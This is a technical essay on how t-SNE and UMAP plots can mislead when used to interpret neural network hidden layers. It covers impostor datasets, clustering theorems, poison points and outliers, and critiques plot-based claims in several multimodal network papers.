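UMAP behaves similarly. In Bergam and colleagues' test, it drew the same clusters for the real cells and the impostor but put them in different positions. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) show in *On UMAP's true loss function* that UMAP's optimization depends little on how strong the similarities between points are, and reproduces little more than the graph that links each point to its nearest neighbors. An impostor has the same graph, which probably explains the matching clusters. UMAP can exaggerate structure even when the data is already two-dimensional. Given 1,000 points from a flat ring, it shrank the ring's width almost to that of a line.

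### What the impostor keeps

Adding the same constant to all squared distances doesn't change their order, so each point in the impostor has the same nearest neighbor as before, the same second-nearest, and so on. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbor therefore makes the same mistakes on both datasets. A linear probe that gives the private coordinates zero weight also works as well as it did on the original vectors. For both datasets, two islands in the plot are still evidence that near neighbors tend to share a label, but they are not evidence of how large the gap between the classes is compared with the spread within them.

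In high dimensions, classes can be easy to tell apart even when their silhouette score is low. Consider two round Gaussian clouds in 4,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centers 20 apart. The boundary halfway between them is ten standard deviations from each center, so the clouds practically never overlap. Yet the average squared distance is 8,000 within a cloud and 8,400 between clouds, and the silhouette score is only about 0.02. The 8,000 common to both averages is noise unrelated to the classes, so a method that subtracts it helps the reader.

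Lee and Verleysen had argued in 2011 that similarities unaffected by a constant shift help SNE and its variants cope with distances that become nearly equal in high dimensions. Bergam and colleagues agree. In one of their experiments, they sampled two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the dimension rose, but the t-SNE plot hardly changed.

The noise has to be spread evenly for this to work. In the earlier example of a layer with one useful unit and 49 noisy ones, the noise's contribution to the squared distance had a standard deviation of almost 2,000 across pairs, while the difference between the classes was only 4. With independent noise of equal strength in $m$ units, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/m}$ times the average, or 20% of it for 50 units and 2% for 5,000. Whether t-SNE filters out the noise depends on how large this variation is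 relative to the difference between the classes.

### Guarantees that clusters will appear

This is consistent with the theorems in t-SNE's favor, which start from assumptions about the data and draw conclusions about the plot. Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in 2018 that t-SNE separates sufficiently distinct clusters, and Linderman and Steinerberger proved a related result in 2019. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) set out the conditions of both theorems and checked them on real datasets.

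Linderman and Steinerberger require a minimum affinity between any two members of a cluster. If the dataset has $N$ points and the cluster has $m$, the condition is

$$p_{ij} \geq \frac{1}{10\,N m}$$

A point's affinities add up to about $1/N$, so an even split among its cluster would give each member about $1/(Nm)$. The condition requires each affinity within a cluster to be at least a tenth of that. If it holds, and the step size and exaggeration are suitable, each cluster in the plot shrinks exponentially fast to a small size. Linderman and Steinerberger argued informally that the shrunken clusters do not overlap, but Li and Mossel point out that they did not prove this.

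Arora, Hu and Kothari proved that t-SNE separates round clusters that are far enough apart. Each cluster $l$ has a typical squared distance $b_l$. For any point in the cluster, at least 51% of the cluster's points must lie within a squared distance of $b_l$, and the squared distance between any two members must be at least $b_l/(1+\gamma)$. Between two clusters, every squared distance must be at least $1 + \gamma \log N$ times the larger of their $b_l$ values. For $N = 2{,}000$ points and $\gamma = 1$, this factor is 8.6.

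They also showed that t-SNE separates round Gaussian clouds of standard deviation 1 in $d$ dimensions if the centers are roughly $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,000 dimensions, $d^{1/4}$ is about 8. If the separation grows at this rate, the silhouette score approaches zero as the dimension grows. The result therefore guarantees separate islands even for data in which the distances within and between clusters are nearly equal, which is consistent with the impostor.

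Both theorems cover the early exaggeration phase, with a factor that grows in proportion to the number of points, whereas programs typically use a fixed factor and continue after that phase. The data also seldom meet the theorems' conditions. At t-SNE's default perplexity of 30, Yang and colleagues found that Linderman and Steinerberger's condition was violated by 9.7% of the pairs within clusters in COIL20, a set of object photographs, and by 65% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Such violations are to be expected, because at a perplexity of 30 most of a point's probability goes to a few dozen neighbors, and distant members of a large cluster get almost none. Arora, Hu and Kothari's condition on the distances between clusters failed in every dataset, for every $\gamma$ that Yang and colleagues tried.

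But t-SNE plots handwritten digits well, as van der Maaten and Hinton showed with a plot of ten clean groups. The conditions are sufficient for a good plot but not necessary. A dataset that violates them can still produce a good plot, though the theorems don't guarantee one.

### Clusters that the plot leaves out

Yang and colleagues also looked for real datasets with clusters that t-SNE fails to show, and presented five. They counted a dataset as well clusterable if its table of affinities, sorted by cluster, has dense blocks along the diagonal and few entries elsewhere. The smallest dataset, SHUTTLE, has 58,000 records with nine measurements each, in three large and four small classes. The others contain engine data, radar profiles of forests, measurements of single cells, and 11 million simulated particle collisions.

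They let t-SNE run for 10,000 steps, ten times the default. It produced one large diamond filled with many small groups for three of the datasets, something close to a ball for the cells, and a tangle for the particle collisions. They then tried perplexities from 10 to 150 on the three smallest datasets, as well as versions of the t-distribution with lighter tails than the standard, but the large clusters still didn't appear.

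Yang and colleagues next checked whether the program had got stuck in a poor solution. Two other optimization methods usually reached lower values of the objective $C$, but the pictures were no better. A different plotting method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, but its layouts had higher values of $C$ than t-SNE's. Because t-SNE minimizes $C$, a better optimizer would not have found these more useful layouts.

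This is good evidence that a plot without islands doesn't rule out clusters, but weaker evidence against t-SNE in general. Yang and colleagues looked for failures, so their five datasets can't show how common they are. They also sorted the affinity tables by manually assigned cluster labels, which leaves some room for judgment about what the right clusters are. In the diamonds, t-SNE did find groups, but much smaller ones than the researchers were looking for.

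### When every point is equally far from every other

Li and Mossel studied the best possible t-SNE plot for $n$ equidistant points. All affinities in such data are equal, so the objective $C$ reaches zero only if all affinities in the plot are equal too, which requires equal distances between all the dots. A plane can hold at most three distinct equidistant points, so four or more dots can meet this condition only by coinciding. The best plot of 2,000 equidistant messages is therefore a single dot. The same happens with any data if the perplexity is set to $n-1$ or more, because t-SNE then counts all other points equally as neighbors of each point.

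Exactly equidistant data are rare, so Li and Mossel extended the result to random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, two such points are almost always nearly at right angles, so all the distances are nearly equal. With high probability, the best plot puts all but a small fraction of the points inside a disc that shrinks toward a point as $d$ grows, and puts the rest close by.

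The theorem's assumptions differ from ordinary use in two ways. It concerns the global optimum, which the program may never reach, and it gives every point the same fixed bandwidth instead of setting bandwidths by perplexity. It also describes a limit that real data approach slowly. The disc's radius shrinks at best at a rate of about $d^{-1/6}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, this is still 0.15 in 100,000 dimensions.

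The fixed bandwidth explains an apparent conflict with Bergam and colleagues, who found that nearly equidistant data can produce any possible plot. The rescaled impostor had squared distances of 0.996 within classes and 1.004 between them. With a fixed bandwidth of 1, neighbors in the same class get only 1.004 times as much probability as the others, so the affinities are almost uniform and the best plot is nearly a single dot. A search for the original perplexity finds a bandwidth of about 0.03, which restores the ratio of 55 and the two clusters. Matching the perplexity prevents the collapse by magnifying small differences in distance, whether they reflect classes or chance.

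Li and Mossel's experiments used 1,000 points and the standard perplexity of 30. For a circle, t-SNE kept most of the structure. For the sphere in five dimensions, t-SNE placed many points next to others that were far away in the data. In 20 dimensions, the plot shrank sharply during early exaggeration and then expanded again. In 100,000 dimensions, even the final plot was smaller.

Li and Mossel then looked for a case where both their theorem and Arora, Hu and Kothari's positive result should apply. They removed a band around the equator of a high-dimensional sphere, leaving two caps. The caps are far enough apart that the positive result suggests t-SNE should separate them, but all the points are so nearly equidistant that the best plot should still be tiny. Li and Mossel offer three possible explanations. The plot may be tiny but show two separate groups when enlarged. Early exaggeration,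 the phase covered by the positive result, may separate the caps before later steps ruin the plot. Or the program may stop at a local minimum that gives a better picture than the global one.

An experiment with 1,000 points in 20 dimensions mainly supports the first explanation. The caps appeared as two distinct groups, but within each group, the points' positions in the plot had no visible relation to their positions on the sphere. Early exaggeration made the groups tighter and scrambled the points within them further, so the second explanation may also play a part. Since most plotting software fits the axes to the data, a reader would see two normal-looking groups and could not tell how small the layout was.

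### Whether such plots are fit for exploration

Some of the loss inside the islands is not specific to t-SNE. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) ask whether any method could draw neighborhoods faithfully in two or three dimensions. They represent the data as a graph in which lines join neighbors. A faithful drawing places all neighbors less than some distance $r$ apart and all other pairs at least $r$ apart. A point with six neighbors, none of them neighbors of each other, cannot be drawn faithfully in the plane, because a disc of radius $r$ around it has room for only five points that are at least $r$ apart.

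Snoeck and colleagues proved that nearly all graphs require many more dimensions than a plot has. For 2,000 points, a faithful drawing in Euclidean space typically needs at least 133 dimensions. That figure counts all possible graphs equally, and in a typical graph, half of all pairs are neighbors, far more than in a layer where each message has 30 neighbors. For graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbors, the required dimension grows much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of points, but still without limit. It also keeps growing with the number of points in clustered graphs, even if 90% of the pairs within clusters and only 10% of the pairs between them are neighbors.

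Snoeck and colleagues note that this is compatible with Arora, Hu and Kothari's guarantee, which concerns clusters as wholes. A plot can put every message in the correct cluster and still give it the wrong neighbors within it.

Researchers disagree about how these plots should be used in practice. Chari and Pachter (2023) used evidence from single-cell genomics to argue that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances and neighborhoods too much to be reliable for exploring data. Others defend the plots because they preserve cluster structure. Bergam and colleagues call the subject contentious and cite a 2025 review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. Its 21 authors include McInnes, who introduced UMAP, and Lee, who had studied the invariance to constant shifts.

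Whether an impostor dataset would mislead a researcher depends largely on how the researcher uses the plot. Hoyt and Owen used t-SNE plots to discover two clusters of bags, and an impostor with the same plot would have led them to the same discovery. In later plots, the two clusters had merged. Measuring how far the network had stopped distinguishing the bags would require the distances between the activation vectors, which cannot be recovered from the plots.

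## How a few added points hide clusters, and how plots hide outliers

An impostor dataset differs from the original in every distance, but Bergam and colleagues found that adding a single point can also ruin a t-SNE plot. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE correctly showed two clusters. When they added one point, which they call a poison point, at the mean of the 400 and reran t-SNE, the clusters disappeared. A PCA plot of the 401 points still showed both clusters, with the new point between them. Samples of 1,000 and 5,000 points gave similar results.

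### Why the mean is close to every point

In 2,000 dimensions, a point halfway between two distant clusters can be closer to the points in both clusters than those points are to one another, whereas in a plane it would be close to neither cluster. The table gives average squared distances for two clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centers 20 apart.

| Squared distance from a point to | 2 dimensions | 2,000 dimensions |
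|---|---|---|
| another point in its own cloud | 4 | 4,000 |
| a point in the other cloud | 404 | 4,400 |
| the mean of all the data | 102 | 2,100 |

Two points from the same cloud each have their own random deviation in every dimension, so noise enters their squared distance twice. The mean has hardly any noise, so noise enters its squared distance to a point only once. In 2,000 dimensions, this makes the squared distance smaller by 2,000, far more than the 100 added because the mean lies 10 away from each center. In two dimensions, the reduction is only 2.

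Without the poison point, at a perplexity of 30, each point's affinities assign more than 99% of the probability to its own cloud. Once the poison point is added, slightly more than half of each point's probability goes to it. With so much probability on one neighbor, the program must widen the bell curve to keep the perplexity at 30, and a wider curve distinguishes less sharply between 4,000 and 4,400. The point's own cloud ends up with about 36% of the probability and the other cloud with about 11%. In the plot, all 400 points are strongly attracted to the same dot, and the attraction within each cloud is much weaker than before.

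The poison point's share grows as perplexity falls, and it reaches 100% at a perplexity of 1. Bergam and colleagues have a proof for a perplexity of 1.

### What the proof covers

Their Theorem 7 compares two datasets with the same even number of points $n$, at least four. In one, all squared distances are 1, so the silhouette score is 0 for any division into clusters. The other consists of two equal halves, with squared distances of 1 within each half and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette score of $1 - 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.42. Adding the same extra point to each dataset gives them exactly the same stationary plots at a perplexity of 1.

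The extra point is again the mean. Its squared distance to every other point is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2n}$ in the unclustered dataset and $1 - \tfrac{1}{2n}$ in the clustered one. Both values are below 1, so the mean is the nearest neighbor of every other point in both datasets. At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbor. The affinities between the original points are therefore all zero, and the two datasets can't be distinguished by their affinities.

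In the clustered dataset, the mean is barely each point's nearest neighbor. If the halves were much farther apart, each point would have closer neighbors in its own half and the proof would fail. The same limit applies to the Gaussian clouds in the table. In 2,000 dimensions, their centers can be up to about 89 apart before a typical point in the same cloud is closer than the mean. At that distance, the clouds have a silhouette score of about 0.42.

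The theorem doesn't cover ordinary use, because the usual perplexities are far above 1. The evidence for typical settings comes from experiments, in which Bergam and colleagues saw a similar loss of structure.

They also chose the worst place for the extra point. In slides for a 2026 talk, Bergam and colleagues describe it as a hub, a point that is a near neighbor of unusually many others, and note that such hubs occur only in data with high intrinsic dimension, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates. *Intrinsic t-Stochastic Neighbor Embedding for Visualization and Outlier Detection* (Schubert and Gertz, 2017) estimates that the handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, behave locally as if they had only about six dimensions.

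Hubs also occur without an adversary. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, explains that in a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the points slightly nearer the center become neighbors of many others, and removing them only turns the next most central points into hubs. But *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports, citing earlier work, that in data with several clusters, hubs tend to lie near the centers of individual clusters. Such a hub pulls together points that are already in the same cluster. A hub has to lie between two clusters to merge them, which is probably much rarer.

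### Why t-SNE pulls outliers in

t-SNE gives every message neighbors, so even a very remote one has affinities in the data that add up to more than $1/2n$. Affinities in the plot fall with distance. If the remote message's dot were ten times as far from the nearest other dot as the two most distant other dots are from each other, its affinities in the plot would add up to only about $1/100n$. That is about a fiftieth of the minimum in the data, so the gradient would pull the dot inward.

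Schubert and Gertz traced part of the problem to the step that makes the affinities symmetric. An outlier has near neighbors, but those neighbors have closer ones, so the probabilities from them to the outlier are almost zero. Averaging the two directions still keeps about half the strength of the outlier's link to its neighbors. Schubert and Gertz replaced the average with the geometric mean, $\sqrt{p_{j|i}\,p_{i|j}}$, which is close to zero when either probability is. In their plot of handwritten digits, the outliers then moved away from the groups instead of attaching to the edges.

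To measure how remote a point is, Bergam and colleagues define an outlier number. It uses the convex hull of a set of points, which in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For a dataset $X$, the outlier number is

$$\alpha(X) = \max_{x_0 \in X} \frac{\text{distance from } x_0 \text{ to the convex hull of the other points}}{\max\{1,\ \text{largest distance between two of the other points}\}}$$

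If the other points span 10 units and one point lies 20 units outside their hull, $\alpha$ is at least 2. A point inside the hull of the others contributes 0.

Theorem 9 states that every stationary t-SNE plot $Y$ with $n$ points satisfies

$$\alpha(Y) \leq 3.266 + o_n(1)$$

where the last term vanishes as $n$ grows. The bound holds for any data and any perplexity. An activation vector could lie a thousand times the width of the dataset away from the rest, and its dot would still be at most about 3.3 times the width of the other dots away from them. The proof shows that the attraction on a more distant dot would exceed the repulsion, so the gradient there could not be zero.

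The bound is loose, because it allows a point three plot widths from all the others, which would be easy to see. But in the experiments, t-SNE plots seldom had an outlier number above 0.2, and they sometimes placed an outlier inside the hull of the other points, which gives an outlier number of 0.

An earlier test had a similar outcome. *A more globally accurate dimensionality reduction method using triplets* (2018) shifted one handwritten 8 far away in a random direction. t-SNE drew it inside the cluster of zeros, which was the nearest cluster in the original space. The shifted point also changed the arrangement of the clusters.

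### Fraudulent transactions

Bergam and colleagues tested the effect on card transactions that other researchers had collected to study fraud. The full dataset has 284,807 transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent. They sampled 5,050 transactions, including 50 frauds, with 30 measurements for each transaction. The t-SNE plot mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, while the PCA plot kept most of the frauds separate.

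All 50 frauds had positive outlier numbers relative to the ordinary transactions, but that is a weak criterion in 30 dimensions. In a round Gaussian cloud of 5,000 points, a typical point lies about 5.5 standard deviations from the center, while the other points extend only about 3.7 in the same direction, so nearly every point is outside the hull of the rest. The comparison with PCA is stronger evidence, because both methods had the same data and only one separated the frauds.

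When Bergam and colleagues added 1, 10 and 100 outliers to two Gaussian clouds, the outliers came to dominate the PCA plot because remote points add so much variation. t-SNE placed the outliers in the two clusters. A researcher interested only in the clusters might prefer the t-SNE plot.

### News articles as a language model represents them

The experiment closest to plotting a hidden layer used 2,225 BBC News articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. RoBERTa, a language model, turned each article into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Bergam and colleagues then added either poison points or outliers and computed the silhouette score of the original articles in the plot, treating the five topics as clusters.

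To make the poison points, Bergam and colleagues split the embeddings into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and averaged one group's center with ten randomly chosen articles for each point. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each article, so the resulting point is close to articles on different topics. Adding 220 such points, about 10% of the dataset, could halve the plot's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 outliers, about half the number of articles, left the topic clusters intact. These outliers had outlier numbers between 0.8 and 1.

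A few well-placed points can therefore make a good representation look poorly organized, and a plot can look healthy despite many abnormal points. But Bergam and colleagues added the poison points deliberately and chose two k-means groups because that number worked well, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary articles would have the same effect.

### UMAP in the same tests

In a dataset of 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, one poison point changed the UMAP plot less than the t-SNE plot. Several poison points could still change the shapes of the UMAP clusters considerably, and Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP's responses varied quite a bit.

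t-SNE often left outliers at the edge of a cluster, whereas UMAP tended to put them deep inside. In the BBC News test, this could make the topic clusters worse. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) found the same behavior in data that were already two-dimensional, where UMAP moved two isolated points into the nearby clusters. The paper attributes this to UMAP's rule that every point must connect at least to its nearest neighbor, and suggests running an outlier detector before making the plot.

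Unusual inputs that resemble one another can form their own clusters. In *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024), X-rays with the same kind of defect formed small satellite clusters in a UMAP plot, and fewer of these appeared with t-SNE. Unlike a single odd image, images that share a defect can be one another's neighbors, so neither method has to attach them to normal images.

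### Looking for unusual inputs in a hidden layer

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers and criticizes many common uses of the two methods, but it rates both as suitable for identifying outliers. Much of the disagreement with Bergam and colleagues is over what "outlier" means. Jeon and colleagues say that analysts typically look for points whose class membership is doubtful, such as the cat images that Hoyt and Owen found inside a cluster of dogs. A plot can show such points because identifying them depends on which points are neighbors. Bergam and colleagues mean points that are far from all others, which a plot shows poorly.

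A better way is to compute an outlier score from the activation vectors themselves. One method, which Schubert and Gertz refined, reuses t-SNE's neighbor probabilities before they become symmetric:

$$\mathrm{SOS}(x_i) = \prod_{j \neq i} \left(1 - p_{i|j}\right)$$

The outlier score of $x_i$ is the probability that no other point picks it if every point picks one neighbor at random. If 30 other messages each pick a message with probability 1/30, its score is about 0.36. If the others have almost no chance of picking it, its score is close to 1, even if its dot is near an island. Schubert and Gertz found no method that was best on every dataset, and they think combining several scores is the most promising direction.

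The plot can still help display the results. *Astronomaly* (2020), a tool for finding unusual objects in astronomical data, colors the dots of a t-SNE plot by anomaly score and shows the object behind a dot when the user clicks on it. The score marks the unusual objects, so the user doesn't have to find them by position.

Bergam and colleagues did not test a layer that fuses modalities, so applying their results to the voicemail network is an inference. A message with an ordinary transcript and a badly corrupted recording might have an activation vector far from all the others, but t-SNE would probably still draw it at the edge of an island of urgent messages, where a reader would take it for an ordinary one. Poison points seem less likely in a layer of 50 units than in one of several thousand, unless the activation vectors vary in only a few directions.

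Research on cross-modal search gives some reason to expect hubs in multimodal networks. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports that an image altered to match the center of all text queries in ImageBind is closer to the queries, on average, than unaltered images are to their correct captions. That hub was created deliberately, but natural hubs also affect search. Across 21 versions of CLIP, *TowerBridge* (2026) reports that a median of 28.1% of failed caption-to-image searches returned a hub. Whether such hubs also merge clusters in a t-SNE plot depends on where they lie, which these search results don't show. One way to check is to count how often each activation vector appears among the ten nearest neighbors of the others, remove the most frequent ones and redraw the plot.

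## A sentiment network plotted after each modality is added

*Gated Recursive Fusion* (Shihata, 2025) describes a network that classifies a speaker's opinion as positive or negative. The network processes the words first, then the video, then the sound, and Shihata drew a t-SNE plot after each step. Positive and negative examples formed separate groups only in the third plot. Shihata concluded that adding the sound had separated the two groups, and that the network collects complementary information from each modality in turn.

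### One fusion block, used twice

The data come from CMU-MOSI, a collection of 2,199 utterances from videos of people speaking, each scored for sentiment from −3 to 3. Standard tools turn an utterance into three sequences of vectors, with 300 numbers for each word, 74 for the sound at each moment and 35 for the speaker's face. The word vectors come from GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

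The network multiplies each sequence by a learned matrix so that all its vectors have the same length, which is 64 numbers in the version of the data that aligns the three modalities word by word. It also adds a code for each vector's place in the sequence. If $M_T$, $M_V$ and $M_A$ are the resulting sequences for text, vision and audio, the network computes three states:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{Pool}(M_T), \qquad h_2 = F(h_1, M_V), \qquad h_3 = F(h_2, M_A)$$

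Pooling merges a sequence into a single vector. $F$ is the fusion block, and it uses the same weights both times. A small output network then turns $h_3$ into a sentiment score.

Inside the block, the current state draws on the new sequence through cross-attention. The block compares the state with every vector in the sequence and takes a weighted average of them, with the largest weights on the best matches. The sequence draws on the state in the same way. After several such layers, the block has an updated state $s$ and a pooled summary $m$ of the new modality, and a gate combines them:

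$$z = \sigma(W_z[s; m] + b_z), \qquad \tilde h = \tanh(W_h[s; m] + b_h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = (1 - z)\odot s + z \odot \tilde h$$

Here $[s; m]$ is the vectors $s$ and $m$ joined end to end, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of $z$ between 0 and 1. If an entry of the state is 0.2, the proposed replacement is 0.9, and the gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.375.

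This design reduces computation when there are many inputs. Ten modalities require nine passes through the block, whereas a network that compares every pair has to handle 45 pairs. The gate value is not a reliable measure of how much the audio contributes. A value near 0 keeps the old state, but $s$ has already drawn on the new sequence by then, so the audio can change the state even when the gate is closed.

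### Modality and depth change together

Shihata's three plots show the three states.

| State | Modalities included | Passes through the fusion block | Appearance of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | text | 0 | classes mixed |
| $h_2$ | text, vision | 1 | some structure, classes mixed |
| $h_3$ | text, vision, audio | 2 | classes separate |

Each step adds both a modality and another pass through the block, so the plots alone can't show whether the audio or the extra processing separated the classes.

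If the pooling is an average, $h_1$ is the average word vector multiplied by a matrix, plus a term that depends only on the number of words. "Funny, not boring" and "boring, not funny" therefore have the same $h_1$, because they contain the same words. Most utterances are easier than these, and an average of word vectors can still hold a good deal of information about sentiment. But the network has not modeled how the words interact before the first plot, whereas the third plot comes after two rounds of attention and gating.

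The output network takes only $h_3$ as input, so training also pushes $h_3$ toward an arrangement that lets that network predict the sentiment. The earlier states only have to contain information that the block can use later. We would therefore expect $h_3$ to be the best separated of the three, whichever modality came last.

Hoyt and Owen's plots of an image classifier showed a similar progression from mixed classes to distinct clusters, although that network received no new input along the way. The accuracy of their linear probes had leveled off well before the clusters appeared, so the layers already contained the class information before the plots showed it.

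The same may be true of the text in Shihata's network. When text comes first, the words reach the rest of the network only through $h_1$, so anything the final state contains about the words was already in $h_1$, even though the classes look mixed in the first plot. That plot is therefore not evidence that the text lacks information about sentiment.

### The order in the plots

Shihata also trained the network with two other orders of the modalities. The share of utterances that each version correctly classified as positive or negative was:

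| Order | Aligned data | Unaligned data |
|---|---|---|
| text, vision, audio (plotted) | 0.781 | 0.771 |
| text, audio, vision | 0.810 | 0.792 |
| audio, vision, text | 0.810 | 0.796 |

Of the three orders, the plotted one has the lowest accuracy on both versions of the data. This doesn't show that audio is unhelpful, because all three networks receive it. Each accuracy figure also appears to come from a single training run, so some of the three-point gap could be chance. In the main comparison with an established method, Shihata used the results from the order that ends with text.

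Shihata concludes from the results that starting with text generally works best, but they hardly support this. The order that ends with text ties for the highest accuracy on the aligned data and has the highest on the unaligned data. It also has the lowest average error in predicting the sentiment score on both, at 0.886 and 0.865, compared with 0.934 to 0.955 for the other orders. One possible reason is that when text comes last, it reaches the fusion block as a full sequence, so the block can attend to individual words instead of a pooled summary. Changing the order therefore changes how the network processes each modality as well as when.

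The network classifies 78% of test utterances correctly, so more than one in five is on the wrong side of its decision boundary. If the test utterances formed two clean groups in $h_3$, a classifier that copied the nearest neighbor's label should do considerably better than that. The dots in the third plot may therefore be training utterances, or the groups may be less pure than the description suggests. Shihata doesn't specify which utterances the plots contain, the perplexity, or the number of t-SNE runs.

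### Controls that could settle the question

Plots for other modality orders would help show why the classes separate. When audio is added second, the classes should separate at $h_2$ if audio is the cause. If the cause is instead the number of passes, or the fact that the output network reads $h_3$, they should separate only at $h_3$, after the video is added.

That test does not rule out the possibility that the classes separate only when all three modalities are present, because this would also happen at $h_3$. A network that processes text, then vision, then vision again would test this, since it has as many passes as the original but never receives sound.

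| Explanation | Text, audio, vision | Text, vision, vision |
|---|---|---|
| Audio separates the classes | separate from $h_2$ | never separate |
| The last state is always the best separated | separate at $h_3$ | separate at $h_3$ |
| Separation requires all three modalities | separate at $h_3$ | never separate |

The network with repeated vision would have to be trained from scratch. Feeding the video twice to the finished network would give the second pass a kind of input it had not been trained on, which could by itself explain a poor result.

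In both tests, a probe should accompany each plot. If a probe on $h_1$ predicted sentiment nearly as well as one on $h_3$, the plots would differ mostly in how the layer arranges information already present in $h_1$. If the probe's accuracy on new utterances jumped whenever audio was added, at whatever stage, that would be much stronger evidence of audio's contribution than any of the plots could provide.

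### Four items with text and audio

Even without the problem of depth, a t-SNE plot would not show how much a modality contributes to the output. Suppose a layer has two units, one for text and one for audio, and four items have the activation vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 10). The correct label is "positive" when the text unit is 1 and "negative" when it is 0. An output that depends only on whether the text unit is above 0.5 classifies all four items correctly.

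t-SNE starts from the distances. From the item at (0, 0), the squared distances to (1, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 10) are 1, 100 and 101. With a bandwidth of 1, the heights of the bell curve at these neighbors are about 0.61, $2 \times 10^{-22}$ and $1 \times 10^{-22}$. The neighbor with the same audio value gets practically all the probability. The same holds for the other three items, so the affinities link (0, 0) with (1, 0) and (0, 10) with (1, 10), and almost nothing links the two pairs.

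The plot will show two tight pairs, each with one positive and one negative item. A reader who colored the dots by class would conclude that the layer fails to separate the classes, although the network classifies every item correctly. Measuring distances in the layer would give the same impression, since the silhouette score of the classes, computed on the activation vectors themselves, is about −0.45. A linear probe would separate the classes because it can put all its weight on the text unit.

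The plot also depends on a choice of scale that makes no difference to the network. If we divide the audio unit's value by 100 and multiply every later weight on it by 100, the network gives the same output for every input. But the audio values now differ by 0.1, while the text values still differ by 1. At the same perplexity, the bandwidth becomes 0.1 and t-SNE pairs the items by text, so the plot now separates the classes neatly.

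When a layer simply joins the vectors of two modalities end to end, the effect of scale is easy to write down. If $t_i$ is the text part and $a_i$ the audio part of item $i$'s activation vector, then

$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = \lVert t_i - t_j\rVert^2 + \lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2$$

The modality with larger numbers, or with more of them, contributes more to the sum and so has more influence on which items are neighbors. But the later weights determine how much the output depends on that modality, and t-SNE doesn't use those weights. In Shihata's network, the sum can't be split by modality, because the fusion block mixes the modalities in every entry of the state.

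Something similar might explain the groups in Shihata's second plot, which appeared after vision was added but didn't match the sentiment. If the facial measurements vary more from speaker to speaker than with the speaker's opinion, the groups could correspond to speakers. Coloring the dots by speaker would be an easy way to check.

A dominant modality can also make a layer's plot separate the classes better than the network's output does. Suppose half the items in a large dataset are negative, with text and audio values near (0, 0), and the other half are positive, with values near (1, 10). Within each class, the text values have a standard deviation of 0.5. With the text unit alone, the classes overlap, and the best boundary classifies about 84% of the items correctly. Adding the audio unit produces two separate clusters. If the output still depends only on the text unit, its accuracy stays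 at about 84%, but a reader who sees the classes separate when audio is added will probably credit the audio with the network's success.

Training would normally lead a network to use such a helpful signal, but the plot looks the same whether it does or not. The information is in the layer, and only the output can show whether the network uses it.

Relating a pattern in a t-SNE plot to the original measurements takes extra work even when there is no output to explain. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) presents an interactive tool for this. The user draws a line along a shape in the plot, and the tool calculates how strongly each original dimension correlates with the dots' positions along that line. For a hidden layer, this would identify units that vary along the shape, but not which modality those units depend on or whether they affect the output.

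### Plots and ablations in four other networks

Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions from their plots. Many also report ablations, in which they remove or replace part of a system and measure the effect, but these don't always test the conclusion they drew from the plot.

*Temporal and cross-modal attention for audio-visual zero-shot learning* (Mercea, Hummel and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to recognize types of video that were absent from its training data. The network places each video near the vector of a class name, such as "playing flute". In the paper's t-SNE plots, the audio and visual input features are poorly clustered, and the joint output embeddings are clearly clustered. As in Shihata's case, both depth and modality differ between the plots. The input features come from networks trained earlier for other purposes, and the output has passed through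 six layers of attention trained on this task.

Mercea and colleagues conclude from the plots only that the network learns useful representations even for classes it hasn't seen. The plot bears on this because two of its seven classes were new to the network. They have better evidence for the value of combining modalities. They trained the same network with only audio, only video and both, and measured the harmonic mean of its accuracy on familiar and new classes. The combination scored far higher than either modality alone on both datasets they tested. On UCF, a dataset of human actions, the network scored 25.4% with audio, 31.5% with video and 50.8% with both. On ActivityNet, another video dataset, it scored 5.8% with audio, 2.9% with video and 12.2% with both.

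Rizaldy, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025), in *HyperPointFormer*, classified land cover using a network with one branch for laser scans, which record shape, and another for images with many color bands, which record how surfaces reflect light. They plotted the network's last hidden layer next to those of three other networks. Theirs separated grass, bare earth and paved parking lots noticeably better than two of them, Point Transformer and its later version. Because these surfaces are all flat, Rizaldy and colleagues hypothesized that the image branch had learned to tell them apart.

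The ablations support part of this. Point Transformer had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 36.8% with laser data alone, 37.1% with images alone, and 52.3% with both. Both kinds of data clearly matter, but Point Transformer has no separate spectral branch. HyperPointFormer, which has one, reached 55.5%, but without the cross-attention between its branches it scored 51.3%, slightly below Point Transformer. Its advantage seems to depend more on the exchange between the branches than on having a spectral branch.

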